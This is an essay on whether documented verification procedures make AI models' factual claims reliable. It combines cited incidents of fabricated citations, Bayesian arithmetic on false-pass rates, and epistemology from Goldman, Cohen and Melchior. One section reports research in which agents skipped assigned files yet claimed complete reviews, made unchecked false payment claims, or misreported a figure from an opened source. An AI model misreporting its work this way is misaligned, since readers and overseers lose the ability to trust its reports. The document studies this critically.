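# Does following documented verification procedures make an AI model's factual claims reliable?

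## What a verification procedure is and what it can establish

A verification procedure is a written series of steps for testing whether a claim is true. Newspapers, laboratories and courts have long used such procedures. Language models, which are computer programs that learn to write from large amounts of text, now follow them too, or appear to. Many of their answers include signs of checking, such as a link to a source or a list of completed checks. Readers can seldom tell from these signs alone how much more to trust an answer, because that depends on the procedure that produced them.

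Suppose a company orders a report from a language model before investing in a rival. Every sentence ends with a link to a real page, followed by the word "verified". One sentence dates the end of a British investigation into Amazon's marketplace to February 2024, but the timetable on the linked government page lists the closing date as 3 November. The company and its report are imaginary, but the sentence about Amazon is real. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a study of how well AI systems do professional investment research, found it in the output of a deep research agent (a language model that searches the web over many steps and writes a report with citations).

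The sentence about Amazon is a factual claim because it describes part of the world and is true or false regardless of what the reader prefers. The links and the word "verified" are the record, the trace that a procedure leaves. NIST's *Record*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, covers any document that contains observations, results or evidence of activities. Compliance means carrying out the steps a procedure requires. Reliability is the share of a process's claims that are true, over a stated range of cases. If the company's procedure required only a working link for every sentence, the report complied fully, but its reliability could still be anywhere from very low to very high.

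Technical standards use the word "verified" in a weaker and a stronger sense. NIST's *Verification*, which comes from forensic science, counts a thing as verified once objective evidence confirms that it meets "specified requirements". If the requirement is a working link, a sentence with a working link is verified. ISS's *verification*, from the Serbian standards institute, applies specifically to claims and requires them to be "materially correct" as well as to conform to the requirements. Most people who read "verified" at the end of a sentence will take it in the stronger sense.

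Fabricated material has appeared in government documents and court cases. Deloitte Australia charged an Australian ministry 440,000 Australian dollars for a 237-page report that contained a made-up quotation from a court judgment and references to research papers that do not exist. Chris Rudge, the Sydney University researcher who raised the alarm, said the report's writers had cited his colleagues' work as "tokens of legitimacy" without reading it, according to Castanet's *Deloitte to partially refund Australian government for report with apparent AI-generated errors*. South Africa withdrew its draft national AI policy in April 2026. A civil rights group had counted at least six invented sources among the policy's 67, according to iAfrica's *South Africa Joins Growing List of Governments Embarrassed by AI Hallucinations*. *GauntletScore* (2026) reports that Damien Charlotin's public database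 listed 2,292 court cases with fabricated or suspect AI content by November 2026.

The usual response to unreliable AI claims is to add more procedure. In September 2026 the Tenth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, proposed a rule requiring a human to verify the authorities, quotations and citations in any filing that a lawyer prepares with generative AI. The protection such a rule gives depends on how the human checks each citation and what they compare it with.

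### When a record of checking supports a claim

A record of checking gives a reader good reason to believe a claim if four conditions hold together:

1. Someone, or some program, carried out the steps.
2. The record is a truthful account of what they did.
3. The steps would catch the claim if it were false.
4. The reference standard, which is whatever the check compares the claim with (a source, an answer key, a measurement), is itself right.

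A reader who has only the record can usually confirm none of these, and each can fail while the others hold.

Skipped steps are common enough to take seriously. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve models sets of files to review and then used the logs to establish which files each model had looked at. One line unique to a file was enough for that file to count. Even so, the models left at least one file untouched in 774 of 1,140 runs. In 152 of those 774 the model disclosed the gap, and a reader of those reports is not badly off, since he knows that the review is incomplete. In the other 622 the final report either claimed a complete review or left the gap out, so the steps were missing and the reader had no warning. (The counts of files come straight from the logs. A language model sorted the reports by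 whether they disclosed the gap, so that split is a little softer.)

An agent can also carry out a check, record it accurately and learn nothing about the claim. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) examined e-mails between language-model agents that traded with one another. The agents sent most of their e-mails with factual claims without checking those claims, and the checks they did make often could not have settled them. They made 137 false claims about payments that they could have checked in the banking ledger, and another 70 about product transfers that no tool could have settled.

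A sensitive check is one that would not pass a claim if the claim were false. (In statistics, "sensitivity" means something else, the share of positive cases that a test detects.) Few checks are perfectly sensitive, so the useful measure is the false-pass rate, the share of false claims that a check passes. Steps that look alike in a log can have very different false-pass rates. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) puts the citations of deep research agents through three tests of increasing difficulty: whether the link opens, whether the page is on the topic of the claim, and whether the page supports the claim. The false date for the Amazon case passes the first two tests and fails only the third. A procedure that ended with the second test would pass every error of this kind, and the paper reports many citations that led to a working, relevant page that did not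 support the claim.

Requiring the model to open a source before citing it doesn't help much either. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes an agent that was asked to look up how well an image-captioning model performs. The agent found the right paper and had its abstract on the screen. The abstract gives a 2.8% improvement on a standard captioning score, but the agent reported 6.2%. A log of that run would contain a successful visit to the correct source even though the reported figure was wrong.

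The reference standard can fail even when the comparison is careful. In *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026), models acting as verifiers received an assistant's answer and the tool output the assistant had seen, and judged whether the output supported every factual claim in the answer. The experimenters wrote two versions of each tool output, one of which omitted disclosures that the other included. When the verifiers saw the fuller version, they reversed their judgments in most cases, with a partial exception for questions of provenance. They had followed their instructions, but the shorter version gave them too little information to judge well. In one test case, the user asks how many documents in an archive date from 1920, and the tool output opens with a line about having found 20. An answer of "20" agrees with that line whether or not the archive holds more.

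### Supported claims and true claims

A claim is supported if its cited source bears it out. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) turned this idea into a test that human judges can apply. Given a passage P and a statement s, the judge asks whether an ordinary listener would affirm "According to P, s". In their example, a paragraph gives George Harrison's date of birth (25 February 1943) and the release date of his first solo album (November 1968). The statement that Harrison was 25 when the album came out passes the test, which allows the listener to do the subtraction.

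Now suppose that the paragraph had a misprint and put his birth in 1941. The listener would affirm just as readily that, according to the paragraph, he was 27, so the claim that he was 27 would be supported but false. Rashkin and colleagues treat the quality of the source as a separate question and avoid any absolute verdict on whether a statement is factual. Later work has used labels more loosely. The hardest of the three tests that Onweller and colleagues used is called "Fact Check", but it compares a claim with the cited page, so a true claim fails if the page doesn't mention the fact.

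Correct claims can also have faulty citations. *Deep FinResearch Bench* includes a report that put the price of Synopsys's acquisition of Ansys at $35 billion. Other sources confirm the claim, but as far as the researchers could tell from a public web archive, the page the report cited never existed. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) describes an AI system that planned correct chemical syntheses but attributed the reaction conditions to papers that had used different catalysts or starting materials.

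So a failed citation does not refute a claim. The Australian ministry relied on this point when it said, in the account Castanet carried, that the "substance" of Deloitte's report stood and that no recommendation had changed. The ministry may be right, but the report's support would have to come from other evidence, because references that do not exist cannot provide any.

### A worked example

Suppose a hypothetical batch of 1,000 claims contains 800 true claims and 200 false ones, and that a strict check and a lax check each leave the same record, "verified", beside every claim they pass. The strict check passes 95% of the true claims and 20% of the false ones. That leaves 760 true claims and 40 false ones, so 95% of the verified claims are true. The lax check also passes 95% of the true claims, but it passes 90% of the false ones. That leaves 760 true claims and 180 false ones, so about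 81% of the verified claims are true, compared with 80% of the unchecked batch.

If someone kept the rejected claims, a reader could use them to tell the lax check from the strict one. The strict check rejects 200 claims, and 160 of these are false. The lax check rejects only 60, and 40 of those are true.

Now suppose a model runs the strict check on a random half of the claims and labels every claim it has not rejected "verified". Of the 500 claims it checks, 400 are true and 100 are false, and 380 of the true claims and 20 of the false ones pass. The 500 unchecked claims, also 400 true and 100 false, all get the label. In total, 780 true and 120 false claims are labeled "verified", so 87% of the labeled claims are true. The 400 that passed the check each have a 95% chance of being true and the other 500 have an 80% chance, but the reader cannot tell which are which.

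Errors in the sources weaken a check even when the model runs it on every claim. Suppose the model runs the strict check on everything, but 40 of the 200 false claims repeat errors in the sources that the check consults, while the sources support all the true claims. The check cannot distinguish those 40 from true claims, so it passes 95% of them, which is 38. It passes 20% of the remaining 160 false claims, which is 32. In total, 760 true and 70 false claims pass, so about 92% of the claims that pass are true. Comparing claims with sources more carefully would let slightly more of the 40 through, since a perfect comparison would pass them all.

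Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, covers every one of these cases. Write b for the share of claims that are true before the check, t for the share of true claims that the check passes, and f for the false-pass rate. Then:

share of true claims among those passed = (b × t) / (b × t + (1 − b) × f)

For the strict check this is 0.76 / (0.76 + 0.04), or 0.95. The same rule is easier to use with odds, because the odds that a claim is true after a pass are the odds before the check multiplied by t / f. The batch starts at 4 to 1. The strict check multiplies that by 4.75 and gives 19 to 1, while the lax check multiplies it by only 1.06. When t equals f, the multiplier is 1 and a pass carries no information, however much work went into the check. This is true of testing whether links open if false claims come with working links as often as true ones do.

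Skipped steps and bad sources affect the formula mostly by raising f, the false-pass rate. A claim that nobody checked counts as a pass, so running the strict check on only half the batch raises f from 20% to 60%. The errors in the sources raise it from 20% to 35%. An untruthful record doesn't change either result, but it leads the reader to use 20% in the formula instead of the correct, higher rate.

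The result also depends on b, a property of the claims rather than the check. If the strict check is run in full and with good sources on a batch in which only half the claims are true, 475 true and 100 false claims pass. So 83% of the claims that pass are true, hardly better than the lax check's result on the original batch. A reliability figure therefore means little unless we know which claims it covers. For the same reason, a single accuracy score for a checker is not enough. *GauntletScore*, which tests an automated fact-checker against source documents, reports the checker's true-positive and true-negative rates separately. If supported claims count as positives, these rates are t and 1 − f, though both measure support and not truth.

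### Four views of what a procedure contributes

People agree on the arithmetic but disagree about how it should affect what a person believes. In philosophy, a belief's justification is whatever makes a person right to hold it. Long's *Epistemic Justification* explains that, on a common view, a justified belief can be false, and that much of the debate concerns how justification is connected with likely truth. On one view, following the right norms of inquiry itself justifies a belief. Reliabilism holds that justification depends on how often a process yields true beliefs, so a procedure matters only through its effect on that rate. Others treat the fact that someone followed a procedure as evidence that the process is reliable, and think the strength of that evidence depends on the procedure and its track record. A more suspicious view, from the study of auditing, is that when organisations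 demand documented checks, producing the documents tends to replace checking.

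## The view that following the right norms is what justifies a belief

Suppose a doctor carefully reads every published trial of a drug and prescribes it, then learns that the company behind the trials invented the data. Her belief that the drug works was false, but most people would still say she was right to hold it, because she weighed the evidence as a doctor should and it contained no sign of fraud. Philosophers who think following the right norms is what justifies a belief start from judgments like this one.

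On the older, duty-based version of their view, called deontological, a belief is justified if the believer has met their intellectual duties in forming and keeping it. The philosopher Alvin Plantinga, who rejects this conception, describes its history in *Reliabilism*, a chapter of his 1993 book on theories of knowledge. He writes that in the tradition following John Locke, the central duty is to believe only on the basis of evidence, and only as firmly as the evidence allows. The doctor met this duty, but a colleague who prescribed the drug after skimming a press release did not, and his belief would be unjustified even if the drug worked.

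According to Graham (2011), in *Does Justification Aim at Truth?*, John Pollock and Joseph Cruz hold that a belief is justified if and only if the believer formed it, or keeps it, by rational procedures. These procedures are steps of thought, such as inferring Q from P and "if P then Q", or coming to believe that a thing is red because it clearly looks red. Pollock and Cruz call the rules for such steps epistemic norms. They also think that correctness is intrinsic to a step, so a correct step stays correct even in surroundings where it mostly leads to false beliefs.

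The two versions differ on people who try hard but reason badly. Weiner (2005), in *Why Does Justification Matter?*, compares a lazy person, who doesn't bother to weigh the evidence, with a stupid person, who can't weigh it properly. Only the lazy person's conduct deserves criticism, but Weiner thinks the two people's beliefs are equally bad as beliefs. The stupid person's belief seems justified if justification is only a matter of duty, but it is unjustified on Pollock and Cruz's version, because the person did not reason correctly.

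Neither version implies that following just any written procedure justifies a belief. The imaginary company in the previous section required only a working link for every sentence. Neither version implies that this procedure justifies belief, because a working link is hardly a reason to believe the sentence it accompanies.

### Two people who reason alike

The best argument for the norm view began as an objection to reliabilism. Lehrer and Cohen first published it in *Justification, Truth, and Coherence* (1983), and Cohen developed it in *Justification and truth* (1984). Philosophers call it the new evil demon problem, after the demon that Descartes imagined deceiving him about the whole external world when he asked whether we know anything. Cohen used the demon to ask what justification is.

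Graham, in *The New Evil Demon Problem at 40*, tells the story with a computer in place of the demon. Norma walks around a park and forms true beliefs about what she sees. Vicki has exactly the same experiences and reasons in exactly the same way, but she is floating in a vat while a supercomputer feeds her the experiences. Nothing around her is as it seems, and she has no means of finding this out. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The New Evil Demon Problem* sets out the argument in three steps, which come to this:

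1. Vicki's beliefs are no less justified than Norma's.
2. The processes that produce Vicki's beliefs are wholly unreliable.
3. So a belief can be justified even though an unreliable process produced it.

The story stipulates the second step, and the third follows if Norma's own beliefs are justified, so the dispute is about the first step. Its defenders argue that Vicki reasons as carefully as Norma does, and that any step a critic calls faulty is one Norma took too. Howell (2019) quotes Cohen as saying that in the demon's world we would have every reason for our beliefs that we have in the actual one. Cohen also thought that people whose beliefs fit the available evidence aren't responsible for circumstances they could not have known about.

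Lehrer and Cohen kept some connection between justification and truth. On their account, a belief has what they called personal justification only if it is probable, given everything the person accepts, that she is reliable about such matters. Vicki meets this condition because everything she accepts supports the view that her eyes work. Lehrer and Cohen also saw some appeal in tying justification more closely to truth, and they recognised a second kind, verific justification, which a person has only if her belief would still be supported once her errors were removed. Vicki lacks this kind because her support depends on the false assumption that nobody is deceiving her.

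A forged record can put a reader in something like Vicki's position. Suppose two analysts receive reports with the same text, the same links and the same log of completed checks. One log is accurate, and a model made up the other. If neither analyst could have discovered the difference, their beliefs are equally justified on the norm view. But real readers can usually do more than Vicki can. The analyst with the invented log could open a few of the cited files, and she has reason to do so if she knows how often models leave files unread without saying so. The right norms may well require her not to trust the log without checking it.

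The argument also does not support the claims themselves. Accepting its second step means accepting that a person can reason impeccably and still be wrong about nearly everything around her. Cohen's point is about whether Vicki's beliefs are justified, and knowing that she had followed every norm would not help a reader decide whether to rely on her reports.

### Procedures that make their own results right

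Following a procedure can clear a person of blame, and in some cases it also settles what the right result is. The political philosopher John Rawls distinguished three kinds of procedure in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He was writing about fairness, but the distinction also applies to inquiry.

A perfect procedure has an independent standard for the right result and a method that is sure to reach it. Rawls's example is dividing a cake equally. If the person who cuts must take the last piece, he will cut equal slices. An imperfect procedure also has an independent standard but no sure method. A criminal trial should convict the defendant only if he committed the crime, but no set of rules can guarantee that. A pure procedure has no independent standard. If gamblers make a series of fair bets, any resulting distribution of money is fair, provided they actually placed the bets.

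Fact-finding procedures are usually imperfect, because someone can follow them correctly and still get a false answer. For example, the claim that the British investigation into Amazon's marketplace closed in February 2024 is false, however carefully it was checked. A few narrow questions have a nearly perfect procedure, such as whether a phrase occurs in a file, since a program can search the whole file. Procedures can also create some facts themselves. A jury's guilty verdict makes it true that the defendant is convicted, but not that he committed the crime.

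In *Democratic Legitimacy* (2009), Fabienne Peter defends pure epistemic proceduralism for one kind of inquiry, democratic deliberation. On this view, the epistemic value of deliberation depends on how citizens conduct it, not on how often it reaches an answer that was already correct. Citizens often disagree about what a correct answer would be, and none of them can settle the matter from outside the debate.

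Peter draws on the philosopher of science Helen Longino, who set out four norms for a critical community in *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002). The community must have recognised places for criticism, and its members must change their views in response to it. They must share public standards for judging theories and treat one another as intellectual equals, though not as equally expert on every subject. These norms give outsiders a chance to expose assumptions that everyone inside the community shares.

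Peter's view is plausible for a question such as how much risk a city should accept from a new chemical plant, where part of the disagreement is about values. It is much less plausible for the closing date of an investigation, which a group could get wrong while satisfying all four of Longino's norms. Longino herself holds that a community's accepted claims count as knowledge only if they also fit the things they describe well enough for the community's purposes.

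### Judging the steps when nobody can check the answer

AI researchers arrived at a related view because training a model requires feedback, and some answers can't be graded in time. *The spectrum* (2022), by Ought, a research organisation that built AI tools for reasoning, gives the example of the long-term consequences of vaccines. A trainer can't wait decades to find out whether a model's forecast was right. Ought therefore recommended judging each step of the work (supervising the process) instead of only the final result (supervising outcomes).

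Its main example is a literature review on whether iron supplements would help a particular person. The reviewer clarifies the question, searches for papers, and checks whether each study's subjects resemble that person, whether it is a randomised trial or a meta-analysis of such trials, and whether its risk of bias is acceptable. The reviewer discards studies that fail any of these tests and combines the rest into an answer. If none remain, he relaxes the question and searches again. A supervisor can judge each step without knowing whether the supplements work.

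Ought's second reason was that models trained on outcomes would learn to make outcomes look good. But Ought conceded that training a whole system on a single measure could almost always improve its score on that measure, and that such systems had beaten more structured ones in computer vision and language processing.

Ought's position is weaker than the norm view. Ought expected a good process to produce correct answers, and compared its position to that of the engineers who expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it. It did not claim that following the right steps would make the telescope a success even if it took no pictures. It claimed that the steps are the best available guide to the result when the result can't be checked.

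In mathematics, researchers can check both a model's reasoning steps and its answers. For *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues trained a language model on grade-school word problems. Versions trained only on final answers got 23.5% of the problems wrong, and versions trained to imitate worked human solutions got a similar share wrong, 22.3%. People then checked the reasoning behind the correct answers. They found at least one mistake in 19.8% of these solutions from the versions trained on final answers, and in 11.4% from those trained on worked solutions. The raters often disagreed, so these figures are rough, but a right answer clearly did not guarantee sound steps.

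Adding a reward model, a second model that learns to score solutions, narrowed the difference. The researchers were surprised that even reward models trained only on final answers gave scores that agreed better with people's judgments of the steps than with whether the final answer was right. Training a model against such scores, with no human-written solutions except a few examples in the prompt, cut the rate of flawed reasoning to 5.5%.

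In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) found a clearer advantage for process supervision on harder problems. They hired people to label 800,000 solution steps as correct, incorrect or ambiguous, and used the labels to train a reward model that picked the best of many candidate solutions. It picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the test problems. On recent science and mathematics exams that the models could not have seen, the process-trained reward model scored 72.9%, against 63.8% for the outcome-trained one and 61.3% for taking the most common answer. Because the two large reward models had learned from different sets of solutions, the researchers also ran a smaller comparison with identical data, and process supervision did better there too. In its post about the work, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, OpenAI said it was unknown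 how far the result would extend beyond mathematics.

These experiments are good evidence that checking steps can lead to more right answers, but weak evidence about Ought's hard case, in which nobody has the answer. Lightman and colleagues measured success by final answers. The people who labelled steps for Uesato and colleagues could see the reference solution, which makes a wrong step much easier to spot, while a person grading a forecast about 2050 has no reference solution to consult.

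In later work, the difficulty is finding a reliable judge of the reasoning steps. Human labels are expensive, so researchers have turned to automated and semi-automated labels, which trade some accuracy for scale (*A Survey of Process Reward Models*, 2025). *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) compares a model trained with a language model judging its reasoning to one trained with a deterministic program checking its intermediate claims. The first model often produced informal, thinking-out-loud text. The researchers suspect that its judge rewarded self-questioning as a sign of careful reasoning, whether or not the claims were correct.

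The contrast between process and outcome is also less sharp than it looked in 2022. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) describes a trade-off in which rewards for outcomes leave room for shortcuts such as memorised patterns, while rewards for steps can make training unstable and reasoning needlessly long. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that training a checker only on whether whole solutions were right can also make it better at finding the faulty step. This worked steadily for a model that was already good at step-by-step checking. A weaker model quickly improved at judging whole solutions, but later in training it got worse at judging the steps. The researchers suggest that it had learned to detect that a solution was wrong without learning to locate the error.

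### Blameless belief on bad grounds

William Alston argued that a person can meet every duty and still lack good grounds for a belief. In one of his cases, a man grows up in an isolated community where everyone accepts the local traditions as authoritative. The traditions describe distant times and places, he has no way to test them, and he has never met anyone who doubts them. Nobody could blame him for believing them, but Alston thought they gave him poor grounds for belief. *Reliabilism* quotes Alston as saying that someone who has done all one could reasonably expect may "still hold a belief on outrageously inadequate grounds".

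This is a serious problem for the duty version. Pollock and Cruz could reply that the man reasons incorrectly, but that reply is awkward because most people learned their history in much the same way, by trusting those around them. If his reasoning is worse than theirs, it is most likely because his sources are worse, which he can't tell from his own perspective.

Plantinga describes a person with a faulty mind who, whenever something looks red to him, finds himself believing that nothing does. He tries as hard as anyone to get at the truth, and trying harder doesn't help. Plantinga concludes that doing one's duty is nowhere near enough for warrant, his word for whatever turns a true belief into knowledge. An AI agent can fail in a similar way, whether or not it has beliefs or duties. The agent described earlier took the steps a citation procedure would require, including opening the right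 paper, and still misreported the paper's result.

Pollock and Cruz never claimed that correct reasoning and a true conclusion are enough for knowledge, so Plantinga's case of a dutiful man who lacks knowledge does not refute them. They can also say that the man is not reasoning correctly, however hard he tries, but then they need to explain what makes some norms correct and others not.

In *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985), Laurence BonJour asked why anyone who wants the truth would care about having justified beliefs if they were no more likely to be true than unjustified ones. The question is awkward for the norm view because BonJour was not a reliabilist. He took the intuition about the demon's victims seriously and, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, complained that Alvin Goldman did not do it justice by granting them a "weak" justification.

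Graham replies in his 2011 paper that norms can aim at truth without reaching it. Pollock and Cruz had assumed that justification aims at truth only if it mostly achieves truth. Since Vicki is justified but mostly wrong, they concluded that justification does not aim at truth at all. Graham points out that people aim at many things they hardly ever achieve, and gives dieting as an example. He proposes that perception has the function of producing true beliefs reliably, and that this function ties perceptual justification to truth even when circumstances prevent perception from fulfilling it. This gives BonJour a reason to care about norms, but abandons the idea that norms are correct independently of truth. On this view, following a verification procedure could justify a belief only if the procedure had some connection with finding the truth.

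Weiner replies to a related objection from Alston, who said that believing on inadequate grounds is a poor way to pursue truth even when the believer is blameless. Weiner answers that if properties are judged only by how well they guarantee truth, reliability also falls short, since nothing guarantees truth as well as truth itself. But nobody can follow "believe what is true" without some way of telling what is true. Weiner therefore values a standard that depends only on the information a person has. Two people who look at identical clocks showing six o'clock, one working and one stopped, have the same reasons to believe that it is six. Advice to trust only the working clock is useless to someone who cannot tell whether hers is working.

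Many reliabilists reject the first step of Cohen's argument instead. They say Vicki has an excuse for her beliefs, which Cohen mistook for a justification. A nurse who gives a patient the wrong drug because the manufacturer mislabelled the bottle has done something she should not have done, though nobody should blame her. On this account, Vicki has likewise broken a norm of belief through no fault of her own.

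However, the comparison with excuses doesn't explain why Vicki's beliefs are epistemically better than those of someone who was brainwashed, a difference Robert Audi observed even though both people may be blameless. Some reliabilists allow for this difference by calling Vicki rational but not justified. *Reliability and Two Kinds of Epistemic Justification* goes further and distinguishes subjective from objective justification, so that Cohen and the reliabilists are not really contradicting each other. *Why There is No Justified Belief at Demon Worlds* defends the objective kind, arguing that the ordinary concept of justification is too splintered to settle the dispute and that a theory of knowledge needs a concept closely tied to truth.

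In practice people need both kinds of judgment. Suppose one lawyer looks up a precedent in a respected database, reads the entry and cites it, but the entry is wrong. Another lawyer cites the same precedent from a chatbot's answer without looking anything up. A court has good reason to punish only the second lawyer, but a judge who relies on either filing will make the same mistake about the law.

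## The view that only the rate of true results counts

The judge in that example needs filings that state the law correctly. A lawyer's diligence helps the judge only if diligent lawyers make fewer mistakes. Process reliabilism applies the same standard to belief in general. In *What Is Justified Belief?*, Goldman (1979) proposed that whether a belief is justified depends on how reliably the process that causes it produces true beliefs rather than false ones.

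Goldman reached this view by comparing good and bad ways of forming beliefs. We call beliefs unjustified when they come from wishful thinking, guesswork or hasty generalisation, which often lead to error, and justified when they come from perception, memory or good reasoning, which mostly lead to truth. Justification also comes in degrees. Someone who watched a mountain goat from 30 yards away has a better justified belief than someone who glimpsed it from a great distance, and close looks are right more often. Goldman set no exact threshold for how reliable a method must be, but he did not require perfection.

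A true belief can also be unjustified. In one of Goldman's examples, Nelson comes to believe a very complex mathematical truth through confused reasoning. His belief could not have been false, since mathematical truths are necessarily true, but it is unjustified.

For Goldman, a person can be justified in a belief without knowing the reliability of the process that produced it. She may remember a fact long after forgetting the excellent evidence she once had for it, and Goldman counts her belief as justified although she can no longer defend it. So a belief's justification doesn't come from a record of checking, and an uncited claim may come from a more reliable process than one with five citations.

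Reasoning needs a slightly different test, because even perfect reasoning can reach false conclusions if it starts from false beliefs. Goldman calls a process conditionally reliable if enough of its results are true when the beliefs it starts from are true. The resulting belief is justified only if those starting beliefs were justified too, so careful arithmetic on figures from a worthless source does not justify believing the answer.

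In a footnote, Goldman admits that a long series of fairly reliable processes can be extremely unreliable as a whole. Suppose a research agent takes ten steps, gets each one right 95% of the time, and gives a wrong answer if it makes any mistake. If the mistakes are independent, its answer is right only about 60% of the time, yet under Goldman's principles the result of every step would be justified. Goldman replies that he is describing the ordinary idea of justification, which people formed without noticing this problem, and that the principles could be strengthened. If only the rate of true results counts, the relevant figure is the 60% for the whole process.

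Goldman also counted only processes inside the believer's own head, though with some hesitation. This is a problem for beliefs formed by reading, because a reader's mental process is the same whether the report is accurate or invented. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) describes Sanford Goldberg's alternative, in which the reliability of a belief based on someone's word depends partly on how reliable the speaker was. A reliabilist account of trust in AI models needs something like Goldberg's version, since the checking happens in the model and not in the reader.

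### Faithful use of a bad procedure

The theory seems harsh on people who do their best with a bad method. Goldman accommodated them in a 1988 paper, "Strong and Weak Justification". G. J. Mattey's lecture notes, *Reliabilism*, explain the paper's main example, in which a person in a pre-scientific culture makes a prediction using a method that everyone around him approves of, such as astrology. We hesitate to call his belief justified, because astrology doesn't work, but we also hesitate to call it unjustified, because he has every reason to trust the method and no training that would let him find fault with it.

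Goldman concluded that "justified" has two meanings. A belief is strongly justified if it comes from a reliable method that the person acquired in a suitable way and has no reason to distrust. A belief from an unreliable method can still be weakly justified, which means that the person is blameless in holding it. The person is blameless if they don't believe the method is unreliable, have no reliable way of telling that it is, and trust no other process that would have shown them that it is.

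Suppose a company tells a model to find a page for every claim, confirm that the link opens and that the page is on the right topic, and then write "verified". The model complies, but many of the claims it marks are false. Goldman's distinction can apply to these claims whether or not a model can have beliefs. They lack strong justification because the method is unreliable, even when followed perfectly. Weak justification depends on what else the model could have found out. If its only tool reports whether a link works and what the page is about, the claims are weakly justified, like the astrologer's beliefs. If the model can read the page, as deep research agents usually can, it could compare a few claims with their sources and discover how often the procedure fails, so the claims aren't even weakly justified.

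One might object that the astrologer could have tested his method by counting successful predictions. Goldman answers that the astrological establishment may explain away its failures in ways the astrologer cannot see through. He concedes that it is vague which tests are "available" to a person. The company's case is vague in the same way. Its managers are blameless at first, but it is hard to say how many complaints about false claims they can ignore before they are to blame.

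Strong justification can also depend on luck, and Goldman accepts this. He compares two reckless truck drivers, only one of whom hits a child, and notes that we hold that driver more accountable. Likewise, if two models followed the same procedure equally well but one had an accurate archive and the other a poor one, only the first would produce strongly justified claims. *Riggs on strong justification* presents Riggs's objection that if justification must lead to truth, it cannot also consist in believing responsibly. Goldman more or less grants this by assigning each demand to a different kind of justification.

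### What it takes to check a claim

Reliability belongs to a process over many cases. In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), Robert Nozick asked instead how a single belief is connected to the fact it is about. Melchior (2022), in *Précis on Knowing and Checking*, restates the account. A person knows a claim through a method only if the claim is true, she believes it through that method, and her belief tracks the truth in two ways:

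1. If the claim were false and she used the method to settle the question, she would not come to believe the claim through it.
2. If the claim were true and she used the method to settle the question, she would come to believe the claim through it.

We test both conditions by imagining situations as similar as possible to the actual one, but for the first condition the claim is false, and for the second it is still true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism* gives an example for each. Smith reads in her tea leaves that the cat is on the mat, and it is. She fails the first condition because she would have read the same thing if the cat had been elsewhere. Jones believes it is Friday whenever Johnson wears a green shirt, and today she is right. She fails the second condition because if Johnson had worn red that Friday, she would have believed it was not Friday.

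Many philosophers now doubt that knowledge requires the first condition. *Checking and the Argument from Inquiry* repeats a well-known case by Ernest Sosa, who drops a bag of trash down the chute of his apartment building. He seems to know that it will soon be in the basement, even though he would have believed the same thing if the bag had snagged on the way, which almost never happens. But he hasn't checked that the bag arrived. To do that, he would have to go down and look.

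Melchior (2019), in *Knowing and Checking*, builds a theory on this difference. Someone has checked that a claim is true only if she used a method to find out whether it is true, the method was suitable, and it correctly indicated that the claim is true. A suitable method is above all sensitive, meaning that it would not have indicated that the claim was true if the claim had been false. She does not need to know that her method is sensitive.

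Melchior's theory excludes three kinds of method:

- Random methods give verdicts that have nothing to do with the facts, as when someone tosses a coin to decide whether to pass a claim.
- Opposing methods always get it wrong, like a program that consults a database in which someone has swapped the labels "true" and "false".
- Monotonous methods give the same verdict whatever the facts are, like a script that adds "verified" to every sentence.

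In the terms of Bayes' rule, t equals f for both the coin and the script, so a pass from either carries no information. The opposing program has a t of zero and an f of 100%, so everything it passes is false. (Melchior assumes that the user doesn't know this. Anyone who did could reverse the verdicts and have a perfect check.)

A process can be reliable without checking anything. Suppose a clerk receives 1,000 claims from a careful reference work, 950 of them true, and stamps every one "verified". Of the stamped claims, 95% are true, the same rate as for the strict check in the earlier worked example. But the clerk would stamp any false claim too, so if only half the claims in a batch were true, only 50% of his stamped claims would be true, compared with 83% of the claims that passed the strict check. On his original batch, the strict check would have raised the share of true claims from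 95% to about 99%.

If a reliabilist counts only the actual rate of true results, a reader who believes whatever the clerk stamps has justified beliefs. Goldman deliberately left open whether reliability means the actual long-run rate or includes what would happen in other realistic situations. On the wider reading, her justification is less secure, because someone could easily have handed the clerk a worse batch. On either reading, the stamp adds nothing, since she would do just as well to believe everything in the reference work. So a high share of true claims among those marked "verified" is not by itself evidence that anyone verified them.

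A check can also catch some kinds of error and miss others. Comparing a claim with its source, for example, can expose a misreading but not an error in the source itself. A check with a false-pass rate of 20% may therefore catch most kinds of error every time and a few kinds never. A reader who knows which kinds it misses can judge individual claims more accurately than one who applies the average rate to all of them.

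Melchior adds that people often check a claim against a particular alternative. Checking that Peter rather than somebody else cleaned the kitchen is different from checking that he cleaned it today rather than yesterday. This explains many problems with citations. Checking that a link opens rules out an invented page but not a misreported figure. If a claim is marked only "verified", the reader has to guess which alternatives the check could have ruled out.

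### Demons and clairvoyants

The evil demon's victim is a problem for reliabilists because her beliefs seem justified although her way of forming them is unreliable. Goldman answered in 1988 that she is weakly but not strongly justified. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Juan Comesaña holds that the sentence "she is justified" can be read in two ways. It is true if it means that her way of forming beliefs is reliable in our world, and false if it means that it is reliable in hers.

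In 1992 Goldman instead proposed that people keep something like mental lists of the processes they have found reliable and unreliable, and call a belief justified if its source resembles an item on the reliable list. The demon's victim relies on her senses, which are on everyone's reliable list, so we call her beliefs justified even after hearing about the demon.

This explains well what people say, but it gives up much of what made reliabilism distinctive. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism* makes the same complaint about a similar move in Goldman's 1979 paper, from actual reliability to what we believe about it. The difference matters in practice. Opening a source and quoting from it is on most readers' approved lists because it works well when careful people do it, but someone still has to measure how well it works when a particular model does it.

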